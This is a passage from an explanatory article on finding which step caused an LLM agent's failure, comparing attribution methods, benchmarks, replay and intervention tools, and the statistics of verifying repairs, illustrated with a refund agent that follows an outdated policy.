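The refund run shows a weakness in each method. A judge that reads the whole run at once sees both the forbidden payment and the old policy, but has to find them among everything else. A judge that goes step by step reaches step 4 before anything looks wrong, and will probably pass over it unless it notices the date. Binary search can discard the half that contains the error early and never return to it.

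The early results were poor. *AgenTracer*, which proposes a trained alternative, reports that the leading reasoning models of its time were generally less than 10 percent accurate. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) reran the three simple methods with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The methods found the exact step in 15 to 22 percent of the algorithm-designed runs and 5 to 14 percent of the human-designed ones.

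### Checking rules and comparing runs

A judge may do better if it has something definite to check. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) have a model write constraints that the run should satisfy, test each step against them, and log every violation with its evidence. An LLM judge then uses this log to choose the critical step. They also annotated 170 failed runs from 11 kinds of task, including incident management and structured business interfaces, and report that AgentRx located the step 75 percent better on average than earlier methods. An engineer can also read the log and disagree with a violated rule. For the refund agent, a rule that any policy it relies on must be in force on the date of the request would catch the error at step 4, but only if the model thinks of that rule.

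*Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to Dify, Coze and n8n, platforms on which companies build workflows by connecting ready-made nodes. Its tool, FlowFixer, generates assertions to check whether required data exists, nodes ran in a sensible order, and outputs agree with inputs. The more assertions a node violates, the more suspect it is. Earlier nodes are also more suspect because they can affect more of what follows. FlowFixer identified the responsible node 4.8 to 33.1 percent more accurately than the methods it was compared with. The preference for early nodes would suit the refund run, but it could mislead an engineer when the error starts in a late node.

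Another approach is to run the same task many times and look for what the failed runs have in common. FAMAS, which Deng and colleagues cite, estimates how suspicious each element is from the variation across repeated runs. The technique comes from conventional debugging, where a common formula, called Ochiai, is

suspicion = failed runs containing the event ÷ √(all failed runs × all runs containing the event)

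Suppose the retailer repeats the refund request 20 times in a test environment, and in 4 of those runs the agent retrieves the old policy and pays the refund. Retrieving the old policy scores 4 ÷ √(4 × 4) = 1, the maximum. Searching the document store, which happens in every run, scores 4 ÷ √(4 × 20), or about 0.45. The difference shows that the problem is in what the search returned. But the payment also scores 1, because it happens in exactly the same 4 runs. The counts can't separate a cause from its consequence, so an engineer still needs to know the order of the steps and which steps depended on which.

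### Training a judge

A company could instead train a small model to find errors, if it had enough runs with the faulty step marked. Marking runs by hand is expensive, so *AgenTracer* produces marked runs automatically by replaying runs with changes and by injecting faults into them. When a fault is injected, the faulty step is already known. The resulting judge is based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) it was trained on 2,500 failed runs. On Who&When it beat much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18.18 percent.

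Methods trained on artificially corrupted runs do not always work well on real failures. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested StepFinder, another such method, and it found the exact step in only 16 percent of Who&When's algorithm-designed runs and 13 percent of the human-designed ones.

### Following dependencies

The most accurate recent methods try to work out which steps relied on which. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues explain that this helps with what they call downstream contamination, where the steps after an error work from a corrupted history and can look worse than the error itself. In one Who&When run, a browsing agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. Its attempts to recover also go wrong, and a judge that scores each step separately may identify one of those attempts as the original error.

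*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first has a model describe how the task should go, based on the task, the agents' roles, the tools and the failed answer. The model does not see the intermediate steps, so the agent's bad reasoning can't influence the description. FALAT compares the run with this description to choose suspect steps, then labels how each later suspect relates to each earlier one. The later step may build on the earlier one, repeat it, correct it, ignore it or introduce a new error, or the earlier step may be a dead end that nothing used. FALAT can then drop a mistake that the agent later corrected, and it traces an inherited mistake back to its source. Finally, it takes up to three remaining suspects and assesses whether fixing each one would recover the right answer. In its best configurations, it found the exact step in 46.0 percent of the algorithm-designed runs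 and 29.1 percent of the human-designed ones.

DeFA, from October 2026, builds the dependencies into two graphs. One of Deng and colleagues' examples is a run in which the agents had to count the films shared by two rankings. They answered five, but the correct answer was six. DeFA diagnoses a run like this in five stages:

1. It shortens very long steps, then works out the conventions of the log, such as which message requests a tool and which one returns the result. It links the matching steps.
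2. If the run is long, it divides the run into segments. When it examines one segment in full, it also supplies summaries of the others.
3. It adds a link wherever a later step used something from an earlier one. In the film run, an agent called WebSurfer retrieves a ranking table at step 12, an agent called Assistant compares the rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the count. The links therefore run 12 → 16 → 19.
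4. It lists steps that may have violated the task's requirements, and traces where each problem came from and what later steps did with it. The result is a second, smaller graph of how the failure spread.
5. A final judge compares the candidates. For each plausible cause, it considers whether the agent could have done the right thing at that point and whether the run would then have succeeded.

In the film run, the table from step 12 ranks *Demon Slayer* tenth, with *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. The Assistant agent counts *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten and leaves out *Demon Slayer*. Step 12 supplied the correct entry, and step 19 repeats the earlier wrong count. DeFA attributes the failure to step 16, as the benchmark's annotators did.

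When Deng and colleagues removed the second graph's links from DeFA's final stage but kept the same candidate steps and evidence, exact accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7 to 40.2 percent. In the full system, the earlier stages pass the correct step to the final judge in 83.2 percent of runs, and the judge then picks it about 63 percent of the time.

### How accurate are the methods now?

Deng and colleagues ran eight methods with the same models on Who&When and on 300 text runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. These are their results, in percent, with the model GLM-5.2. "±1" and "±3" count an answer as correct if it is within one or three steps of the right one.

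| Method | Who&When, exact | ±1 | ±3 | Pro, exact | ±1 | ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17.9 | 46.7 | 68.5 | 69.7 | 80.0 | 89.3 |
| Step by step | 27.2 | 41.3 | 60.9 | 69.0 | 77.3 | 87.7 |
| Binary search | 31.5 | 44.6 | 60.9 | 64.3 | 74.0 | 91.7 |
| AgentRx | 38.6 | 51.6 | 67.9 | 68.0 | 81.7 | 89.3 |
| DeFA | 52.7 | 57.1 | 71.7 | 80.3 | 89.3 | 95.3 |

DeFA also had the highest exact accuracy with two other models, and it averaged fewer than nine model calls per run. It identified the responsible agent in 72.3 percent of the Who&When runs. It was much weaker at identifying the type of mistake, with 41.0 percent accuracy on Pro. Long runs remain a serious problem. Exact accuracy on Who&When was 45.8 percent for runs of 11 to 32 steps but 17.2 percent for runs of 33 to 130 steps.

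On Who&When, a judge that reads the whole log at once picks a step exactly one away from the correct one in 28.8 percent of runs, compared with 4.4 percent for DeFA. Deng and colleagues converted every method's answers to the benchmark's own step numbering, so a difference in numbering should not be the cause. The judge may be miscounting steps in a long log or picking the message next to the faulty one. Either way, much of DeFA's advantage comes from having fewer near misses. Its lead over reading the whole log at once is 34.8 points when the answer must be exact, 10.4 points when it can be off by one step, and 3.2 points when it can be off by up to three.

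Scores from different papers are hard to compare because they depend so much on the model behind a method. The method CHIEF, for example, scored 37.3 percent on the algorithm-designed runs when Rafi and colleagues tested it with MiniMax 2.5, but 25.9 percent when Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o. The samples are also small. With 184 runs, DeFA's score of 52.7 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points either way from chance alone. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues test on half of each set, so they have only 29 human-designed test runs, and each one changes the score by 3.4 points.

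### Natural and injected errors

The same judge finds 17.9 percent of the errors in Who&When, reading each run all at once, and 69.7 percent in Who&When Pro. The benchmarks differ most in where their errors come from. In Who&When, the agents failed on their own, and people decided afterwards which step caused the failure. *Who&When Pro* starts from successful runs, replays each one exactly up to a chosen step, and injects an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the runs whose outcome changes from success to failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the faulty step is known. The benchmark's dataset page, *whowhen pro*, sorts the errors into 17 types, such as hallucination, goal drift and inadequate verification.

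An injected error might be easy to find because the injection leaves traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested this with a simple classifier that scores each step by its words alone and can't compare steps. They ran it on the two agent systems in Pro's text runs that record the agent's reasoning, and it found the faulty step in all 311 ALFAgent runs and 95.2 percent of 3,276 smolagents runs. In 310 of the ALFAgent runs, the recorded reasoning also stops at the injected error, so a rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is almost always right.

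This is a serious problem for judges trained on such data. Xu and Gao trained small models on the ALFAgent runs, which scored at least 99.7 percent, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao then added ordinary reasoning to the steps after the error, the trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, because the judges had learned to detect where the reasoning stops. A company that trained a judge by injecting faults into its own agents could make the same mistake and would not notice until it tried the judge on real failures.

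It doesn't explain the 69.7 percent, because that judge had no training on the benchmark. In Xu and Gao's test, the added reasoning lowered the two untrained judges' scores by at most 9 points. They also examined AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes 108 injected failures with 55 natural ones. A trained word classifier scored 65.7 percent on the injected failures and 20.0 percent on the natural ones. GPT-4.1, with no such training, found 48.1 percent of the injected errors and 54.5 percent of the natural ones, while DeepSeek V4 Pro found 63.9 and 54.5 percent. The groups are small and cover different kinds of task, but these results don't suggest that injection alone makes errors 50 points easier for an untrained judge to find.

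Other features of the benchmarks probably account for much of the gap. One is the position of the error. In smolagents, which supplies more than half of Pro's text runs, the injected error is at the final step 52.1 percent of the time, so there are no later symptoms to mislead the judge. Near misses also account for part of the gap. When the judge reads the run all at once, the benchmarks differ by 51.8 points for exact answers but by 20.8 points for answers within three steps. Length also contributes, since Who&When has runs of up to 130 steps and accuracy falls in long runs. But length can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4.1 found the exact error in 58.8 percent of ALFAgent's runs, which have 30 steps each.

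The remaining difference is in the reference answers. Pro's builders know where they put the error, and the scoring accepts more than one answer for some runs. In Who&When, a judge that picks a reasonable step gets no credit if the annotators picked another. Xu and Gao did not audit the original Who&When, so how many points each of these factors accounts for is unknown. The lower scores are the better guide for a company because its agents' errors will occur naturally.

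### Which step is at fault in the refund run?

The definition picks step 4 of the refund run only if step 4 was wrong. An engineer who expects the agent to ask for the policy in force today will call its search query a mistake. Another might think the query was fine and that any agent should check the date of what it receives. This engineer would place the error at step 5, the first step where the agent could have noticed the date. But the omission is hard to assign to one step, because the agent could also have checked at steps 6, 7 or 8. A third might blame whoever left the old policy in the document store, and that wasn't a step in the run.

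Correcting either step 4 or step 5 would stop the payment, so a rerun can't settle the disagreement, which is about what the agent's job includes. Each answer leads to a different repair, and if a tool reports only "step 4", the engineer still has to choose between them. A more useful report would show that the search returned the old policy at step 4, nothing checked its date, and the agent relied on it at step 9. FlowFixer partly does this by naming a cause as well as a node. Its 16 causes include a retrieval error and missing verification of inputs, and the refund run arguably has both.

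The definition can also miss the actual mistakes when a run has more than one. Suppose the agent also misreads the purchase date at step 6, so that the refund would look valid even under the current policy. Correcting step 4 alone no longer prevents the payment, because the misread date still leads to it, and correcting step 6 alone doesn't either, because the old policy allows the refund anyway. The earliest single correction that works is now to decline the payment at step 9, so under the definition, the run went wrong at step 9, where the two mistakes combined, and not at step 4 or step 6, where the agent made them.

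Rafi and colleagues allow for several causes by looking for the smallest set of steps whose correction would fix the run. That doesn't solve this case, because step 9 alone is a smaller set than steps 4 and 6 together. Step 9 might satisfy an engineer who wants a safeguard, since a check on payments would stop both mistakes, but it would reveal very little about why the agent keeps misunderstanding refund requests.

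### Do experts agree?

In and colleagues asked their three experts to independently mark every step that contributed to each of 289 failures. All three marked 16.2 percent of the steps that anyone marked, two marked 27.8 percent, and only one marked 56.1 percent. Some of the disagreement is about strategy. In one example, an analyst expects the agents to search the web first and faults them for writing code, while another accepts either approach.

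In and colleagues conclude that language models only seemed bad at this task because benchmarks allowed just one right answer. They had six models rank the suspect steps and compared the rankings with the experts' votes, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top of the list. On runs of human-designed systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, much better than the 0.13 for a random ranking. But the conclusion goes too far, because the method used to find the step clearly matters too. On Who&When, with the answers unchanged and the same model behind every method, exact accuracy ranges from 17.9 to 52.7 percent.

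The experts also had more room to disagree because they had to list every contributing step, which is a longer and more subjective task than picking the one step that decided the outcome. Zhao and colleagues' annotators agreed much more closely about coding agents, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. But both annotators started from the same draft, written by Claude Opus 4.6, which probably made their answers more similar.

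People seem to agree most on broader questions. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports a kappa of 0.929 when people sorted failures on a software benchmark into categories, including whether the agent or a defective task was to blame. An automated judge that could run code and tests came close, at 0.833. A company could reasonably start with this kind of sorting, since there is no point in searching for the agent's mistake if the task was impossible.

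Disagreement can also come from missing evidence. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) distinguishes an error's origin from the first visible deviation and from later symptoms, and examines whether a trace contains enough information to tell them apart. It cites the TraceElephant benchmark, on which full traces, including the agents' inputs, improved attribution by up to 76.5 percent over traces of outputs alone.

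### Is within three steps close enough?

When a method's answer is within three steps of the error, an engineer has seven steps to read. That saves a lot of reading in a run of 100 steps but very little in a run of ten. In a ten-step run, always guessing step 5 would land within three steps of any error from step 2 to step 8. The ±3 scores on short runs therefore make every method look better than it is, and a company should compare them with the score of a fixed guess on runs of the same length.

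It also matters whether the judge blames a step before or after the one where the run went wrong. If it blames step 7 of the refund run, its explanation will concern the wrong event, and the engineer has to know to look backwards. Blaming step 1 is an equally large error, but an engineer who reads forward from there will soon reach the old policy. The true source can also lie outside the window, as it does in the refund run if the judge blames the payment, so the engineer needs to see which earlier results the blamed step used.

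Near misses do more harm when software acts on the answer. A program that rewrites the blamed step and tries again will change the wrong thing, and a system that sends each failure to the team responsible for an agent will send some to the wrong team, since neighbouring steps often belong to different agents. A large set of diagnoses can still be useful even when many are imprecise. Deng and colleagues used DeFA's diagnoses to revise agents' written instructions for spreadsheet work, and accuracy on 100 new tasks rose by 6 to 15 points compared with the existing method of analysing failures. When a revision draws on many runs, a few wrong diagnoses may do little harm. An engineer who has to explain one $480 refund has only one run to examine, and for that run a score of 52.7 percent is a reason to treat the judge's answer as the first place to look.

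## Can a failure be reproduced and a repair checked?

An engineer can test a judge's diagnosis of the refund run by correcting step 4, running the agent again and seeing whether it still pays. One rerun is weak evidence, because an agent's failure may disappear even when nobody has changed anything. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) gave small models back-office tasks at a simulated online retailer and had them retry each failed task twice. Only 78 of the 124 failures recurred in at least one retry.

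### Why two runs differ

The most familiar reason that the same prompt can produce different replies is sampling. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply each time.

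In practice, a model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

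The cause was the load on the server. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round their results, so the order can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is computed as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is computed as 0.1. A tiny difference in rounding can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

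The engineers rewrote the operations involved so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were then identical. The new operations are slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. A company that runs its own model can make this change, but one that rents a model has to rely on the provider to make it.

If the agent always gave the same reply to the same prompt, the refund failure would be much easier to reproduce, but no less likely. The agent might still pay another customer who made the same request in different words.

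Other things change between runs too:

| Source of variation | Example in the refund run | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The model words its search query differently | Reuse the recorded reply |
| Server batching | The provider's servers are busier, which tips a close choice between two tokens | Reuse the recorded reply, or run the model on software like Thinking Machines' |
| Model updates | The provider puts a new model behind the same general name | Request a dated version, for as long as the provider offers it |
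| Tools and data | Someone has deleted the old policy | Reuse the recorded search result, or restore a copy of the document store |

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured the combined effect on 536 failures by three multi-agent systems doing web tasks. They reran each failure in full three times. Even at temperature zero, only 68 percent of the reruns produced the same failure, and 41 percent of the failures recurred in all three reruns. If every failure had the same 68 percent chance of recurring, only about 31 percent would recur all three times, so some failures must be more likely to recur than others. Successes were no more repeatable than failures. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 reruns failed.

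Failures may also get harder to reproduce as agents improve. Canale and Soulis tried to collect repeatable failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, the strongest of their small models. They found three in 210 attempts. When they restarted those runs partway through, the agent succeeded 60 to 80 percent of the time.

### How replay works

Replay avoids some of this variation by reusing what happened the first time. SymTrace, the tool that Luan and colleagues built, works like this:

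1. During the original run, it saves every request to a model or tool, together with the result.
2. For the replay, it restarts the agent from the same task and settings. Each time the agent makes a request, SymTrace intercepts it and compares it with the saved one.
3. If they match, SymTrace returns the saved result without calling the model or the tool. If they don't match, the replay stops.
4. At a step the engineer has chosen, SymTrace reconnects the live model and tools. The run continues from there as a new branch, or fork, with whatever change the engineer has made.

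With no change at the fork, replay reproduced the original failure 81 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for full reruns. The benefit was larger when replay held more of the run fixed. Replay added 10 points when the fork came after two or three recorded events, as it did for most of the failures, and 26 points when it came after nine or more. Replay should therefore help most with long runs that go wrong late.

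Saved results are enough to reproduce a failure if the agent only reads text. An agent that edits files or browses the web also needs its surroundings restored from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the state at a given step. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney et al., 2025) describes AGDebugger, a Microsoft tool that saves a checkpoint before each message between agents. For a web-browsing agent, the checkpoint holds the page address and scroll position, but not the scripts running on the page or the data on the website's servers. Epperson and colleagues consider this good enough because the agent looks at the page again before it continues.

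*ReplayRCA* restores the exact state by repeating every recorded action from the beginning, and checks that each result matches the original byte for byte. This works because the retailer is a simulation in which the same action always has the same effect. A real company has to build something similar for its own systems or accept approximate checkpoints.

### Where replay breaks

A recording contains results only for the calls the agent made in the original run. Suppose the engineer rewrites the refund agent's instructions, and at step 4 the agent now calls `get_current_policy` instead of searching. The recording has no result for that call, and the old search result came from a different request, so the replay has to stop, call the live tool or use a simulated one.

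Using live tools in a replay brings back the variation that replay was meant to remove. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia answered a request normally in the original run but returned a "too many requests" error during the replay. The agent still failed, but for a different reason. In the refund case, if someone has cleaned up the document store since the failure, a live search will return the current policy and the problem will seem to have gone away by itself.

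Some actions also can't be undone. Epperson and colleagues give the example of sending an email. If the engineer replays step 9 with the real payment service connected, the customer gets another $480. The retailer needs a test version of the service that closely resembles the real one. A test version that always approves payments, for example, would hide any failure that begins with a rejected payment.

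### Changing one step and watching what happens

Replay lets the engineer test whether the old policy caused the payment, which the trace alone could not show. They restore the run to the end of step 4, replace last year's policy with the current one in the search result, and let the agent continue with a test payment service. They do this 20 times, then another 20 with the old policy left in. If the agent pays in 18 of the unedited runs and 1 of the edited ones, the policy's text was the cause. If it pays in 18 of each, the cause is something else, and the engineer could then keep the old policy and try a calmer version of the customer's message.

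This experiment doesn't show why the search returned the old policy. To find out, the engineer would fork the run just before the search, change the query and leave the document store unchanged. If better queries also return last year's policy, rewording the agent's instructions is unlikely to help.

The unedited runs are essential because an agent sometimes recovers just from being restarted, and without them that recovery would look like a repair. Canale and Soulis call these runs a placebo, and they score a diagnosis by the success rate with the edit minus the success rate without it. They tested this on 62 failures, chosen because the agent rarely recovered when restarted just before its first irreversible action. When they restarted these runs at random steps and changed nothing, 27.7 percent of the attempts still succeeded.

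They then asked 13 models to diagnose each failure and propose one replacement action. Grok 4.7 did best, raising the success rate by 51 points over the placebo, although its lead over the other models could be due to chance. In one of the failed runs, the agent owed a customer compensation for late deliveries and sent an incomplete email. These were some of the proposed corrections:

| Replacement action | Successes with the edit | Successes with the placebo |
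|---|---|---|
| Send a corrected email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change a refund from €2.66 to €12.26 at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Correcting the refund made things worse. The other two edits both appear to work, though they are at steps far apart, so here too either one may be enough on its own. But the evidence for the edit at step 34 is weak. If it had no effect and three of the ten attempts succeeded anyway, all three would be in the edited group by chance one time in 12.

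### How well does automated intervention work?

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole cycle by adapting AGDebugger. It divides a failed run into trials, each starting when the agents make a new plan. For every trial, a language model guesses which step went wrong and writes a correction, either to the plan or to an instruction that the coordinating agent gave another agent. DoVer then replays the run up to that step, inserts the correction and lets the agents continue. It repeats this three times.

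The corrected runs succeeded 17.6 percent of the time on the harder sets of web research tasks and 27.5 percent on an easier set. On mathematics problems, with a different agent framework, they succeeded 49 percent of the time.

DoVer also uses the reruns to judge the original guess. It counts a guess as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed, partly validated if it leads to progress but not success, and refuted if the agents mostly carry out the correction but still make little progress.

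| Task set | Corrected trials | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty (assistant tasks) | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

Most results on the harder tasks are inconclusive, usually because the agents didn't follow the correction. In one case, DoVer instructed the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one screen instead. Ma, Zhang and colleagues added the missing tool and improved the handling of PDF files, after which DoVer could solve three of the inconclusive cases. Engineers can therefore use inconclusive results to find out what an agent is unable to do.

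The validated results need more caution because DoVer compares the corrected run with the original failure, not with a rerun after an irrelevant edit. If the refund agent retrieves the old policy in one run out of five, there is a 90 percent chance that at least two of three reruns would succeed after an irrelevant edit at step 3. DoVer would then record the wrong diagnosis as validated.

How much this affects DoVer's own figures depends on how often the agents fail. They failed 26 of the 28 AssistantBench tasks, so luck probably explains little of the result there. But they failed only 214 of the 2,400 mathematics problems. An unedited second attempt might have solved many of those 214, so it is hard to attribute the 49 percent to the corrections.

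Luan and colleagues provide the missing comparison for web tasks. These are the shares of the 536 failures that each method repaired:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the whole task | 3 | 6.9% |
| Rerun after the agents criticize their own answer | 3 | 4.3% |
| Rerun with advice from a separate critic | 3 | 3.7% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
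| Intervene at a suspicious step, with guidance based on the symptom | 1 | 20.1% |

One well-chosen intervention was almost three times as effective as three fresh attempts. This is good evidence that targeted intervention does more than give the agent another chance, although the experiment can't separate the effect of choosing the right step from that of the guidance.

Agents may get the right answer on a rerun even though the original problem remains. In one task, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but they couldn't extract the weather data. In a rerun they still couldn't, but they guessed 30 percent from general historical patterns, and the benchmark accepted the answer. Checking a repair therefore requires reading the new trace as well as the result.

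*AgentDebug* gives the agent feedback about its mistake and reruns it from the faulty step. To find that step, it checks every step for errors in memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system, then picks the critical one. The project's code page, ulab-uiuc's *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, describes a test set of 200 annotated failures: 100 from simulated household tasks, 50 from GAIA and 50 from online shopping. AgentDebug identified the faulty step 17 percent more accurately than the best alternative. Its feedback raised task success by up to 26 percent in relative terms, which would take an agent from 50 completed tasks out of 100 to 63.

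Huo and colleagues conclude from these gains that accurate attribution directly predicts good repairs. Canale and Soulis found a weaker connection. They scored 13 models on how often each identified the same faulty step as most of the others, and on how well each repaired failures. The correlation between the two scores was 0.43, and GPT-6 Astra ranked first on agreement but eighth on repair. Finding the faulty step evidently helps, but a model also has to work out what the agent should have done there.

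### Can people do it by hand?

AGDebugger lets a person do manually what DoVer automates. The user reads the agents' messages, edits one and restarts the run from there, while a diagram shows where each new branch departs from the original. Epperson and colleagues tested it with 14 people at Microsoft, on two runs in which a team of five agents had answered a research question wrongly. One question was how many at-bats a certain New York Yankees player had in the 1977 season.

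Six people looked for the errors, each using AGDebugger on one run and a version without the editing features on the other. They spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit, and they described the errors equally well with both versions. Five of the six preferred the version with editing.

Another eight people received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. Two succeeded, and both had edited messages early in the run. More than half of the 24 edits made an instruction more specific, for example by telling the browsing agent to sort a table before reading its first row. On average, participants rated the ability to go back and edit messages 4.9 out of 5.

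The high rating is compatible with the low success rate because the participants were also learning how the agents worked. But several couldn't tell whether an edit had made a difference, since the agents' replies would have varied anyway. Epperson and colleagues suggest running the same edit several times. A tool that ran every edit ten times, alongside ten unedited runs, would show whether the edit had an effect more directly than a single new branch does.

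### How many runs does a repair need?

Editing a recorded run tests a diagnosis but doesn't change the agent that customers use. To repair that agent, someone has to change its instructions, tools or data.

FlowFixer, a tool from Ma, Wang and colleagues, repairs workflows automatically. It matches the cause of a failure to a repair strategy, such as validating a format or restructuring the workflow, and then inserts, removes, replaces, appends or swaps nodes. Before running the changed workflow, it checks the change against rules it has inferred for every node, to filter out patches that would break something else. It repaired 71.3 percent of the failures, which was 11.9 to 27.6 percent better than other methods.

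Checking a repair takes more runs than most people would expect. Suppose the refund agent pays wrongly in 10 percent of runs. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is 0.9 to the power of n, which first falls below 5 percent at n = 29, so an engineer needs 29 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once. Ten correct runs in a row would happen 35 percent of the time even without a repair.

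After a repair, a series of clean runs puts an upper limit on the remaining failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three:

- 30 clean runs show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about 10 percent. That is no better than where the retailer started.
- 300 clean runs bring the limit down to 1 percent.
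- 3,000 clean runs bring it down to 0.1 percent. At 28.53 cents a run, they would cost about $860.

It takes even more runs to show that a repair has reduced a fault without removing it. To detect a fall from 10 to 5 percent, the number of runs needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level), and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one (the power). Larger improvements take far fewer runs to confirm, with a fall from 10 to 1 percent requiring about 100 per version.

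Replaying a run from a fork can reduce the number of runs needed for diagnosis because it can make a rare failure common. The search may return the old policy in only 10 percent of full runs, but if every replay starts with that policy already in the prompt, the agent might pay 90 percent of the time. Ten replays with an edit and ten without it would then normally be enough to show an effect. If the repair changes the search itself, however, the engineer still has to test it from the beginning of the run, where the failure is rare.

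These calculations assume independent runs and apply only to the requests that the engineer tested. Running one customer's message 400 times measures how the agent handles that message. A sample of 400 different requests is a better measure of the agent's overall performance, but it can miss a fault that only one unusual request triggers.

Companies also need a measure of consistency. The benchmark τ-bench, which tests customer service agents, popularized pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeded in c out of n trial runs, the estimate is

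pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The result is then averaged over all the tasks. Take a refund request that the agent handles correctly in 16 of 20 runs. Its ordinary success rate is 80 percent, but pass^3 is (16 × 15 × 14) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18), or 49 percent. The similar-looking pass@3, the probability of at least one success in three attempts, is 99.6 percent. A high pass@3 is useful for a coding agent if tests can pick out the attempt that worked. It is no comfort to a retailer whose agent pays real money on every attempt.

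### Turning a failure into a test

Once the retailer has repaired the agent, it should keep the failed request as a regression test, which engineers run after every change to make sure that an old fault hasn't returned. The test for the refund run could contain two assertions, or conditions that must hold:

- Before any call to `issue_refund`, the agent has retrieved a policy that was in force on the date of the request.
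- At the end of the run, the test payment service has paid nothing for this order.

The first assertion is about the trajectory, and the second is about the end state. An end-state test lets the agent reach the right result by any route, but it also passes an agent that read last year's policy and declined to pay for an unrelated reason. A trajectory assertion catches that agent, but it can also fail a good run that took an unexpected route. The *ReplayRCA* simulation checks only the end state, including every refund to the cent and every required email, so it doesn't need a language model to grade the result.

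*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) combines assertions on traces with mocked model replies, which are fixed replies an engineer has written or recorded in advance. These tests are fast and repeatable, and they work well for checking that the harness blocks a forbidden payment when the model requests one. But they don't test whether the model will make that request, so they will still pass after a provider updates the model. The evidence for the method is also qualitative and comes from case studies.

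Tests with a live model need a pass-rate threshold instead of a single pass or fail. If the retailer requires 20 clean runs out of 20, an agent with an acceptable failure rate of 1 percent will fail the test 18 percent of the time. Engineers who see that many false alarms may start to ignore them.

Huo and colleagues report that developers have no accepted measure of when testing is sufficient, so they rely on their own choice of edge cases, samples of past trajectories and groups of similar requests. The researchers suggest measuring how many patterns of tool use, memory states and effects on outside systems the tests cover. Platforms such as LangSmith and Langfuse already record much of this information, but developers seldom turn what they notice in a trace into an automatic test.

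In open-source projects, most testing concerns whether the agent does its job. Dai, Openja and Shin (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 agent projects and found that they mainly checked basic functions and restricted high-risk actions, which gave only partial protection. Tangent, another 2026 study of open-source agents, by Huo and colleagues, found that roughly 7 to 8 percent of tests address security, performance and similar requirements. Most of those concern security, so very few test resilience, such as what an agent does when a tool times out. Such a test is worth having for the refund agent, which may try again and pay the customer twice if the payment service sends the money but its confirmation never arrives.

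## Does an agent's written reasoning show why it acted?

Replaying the refund run 40 times can show whether last year's policy caused the $480 payment, but reading the agent's reasoning takes only about a minute. Most current models write a chain of thought, text that works through the task, before they answer or request a tool call. At step 9, the refund agent might write, "The policy allows refunds within 60 days. This order is 41 days old, so I will refund $480." In this invented case, the text gives the policy as the reason for the refund, and the replays would confirm it. An engineer who hasn't run the replays has to decide how much to trust the text.

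### Reasoning before an action and explanations after it

A chain of thought is the most convenient evidence of an agent's reasons because it is in plain language and appears just before the action in the trace. Since each token depends on the text before it, the sentence about the 60-day limit can affect whether the model requests the payment.

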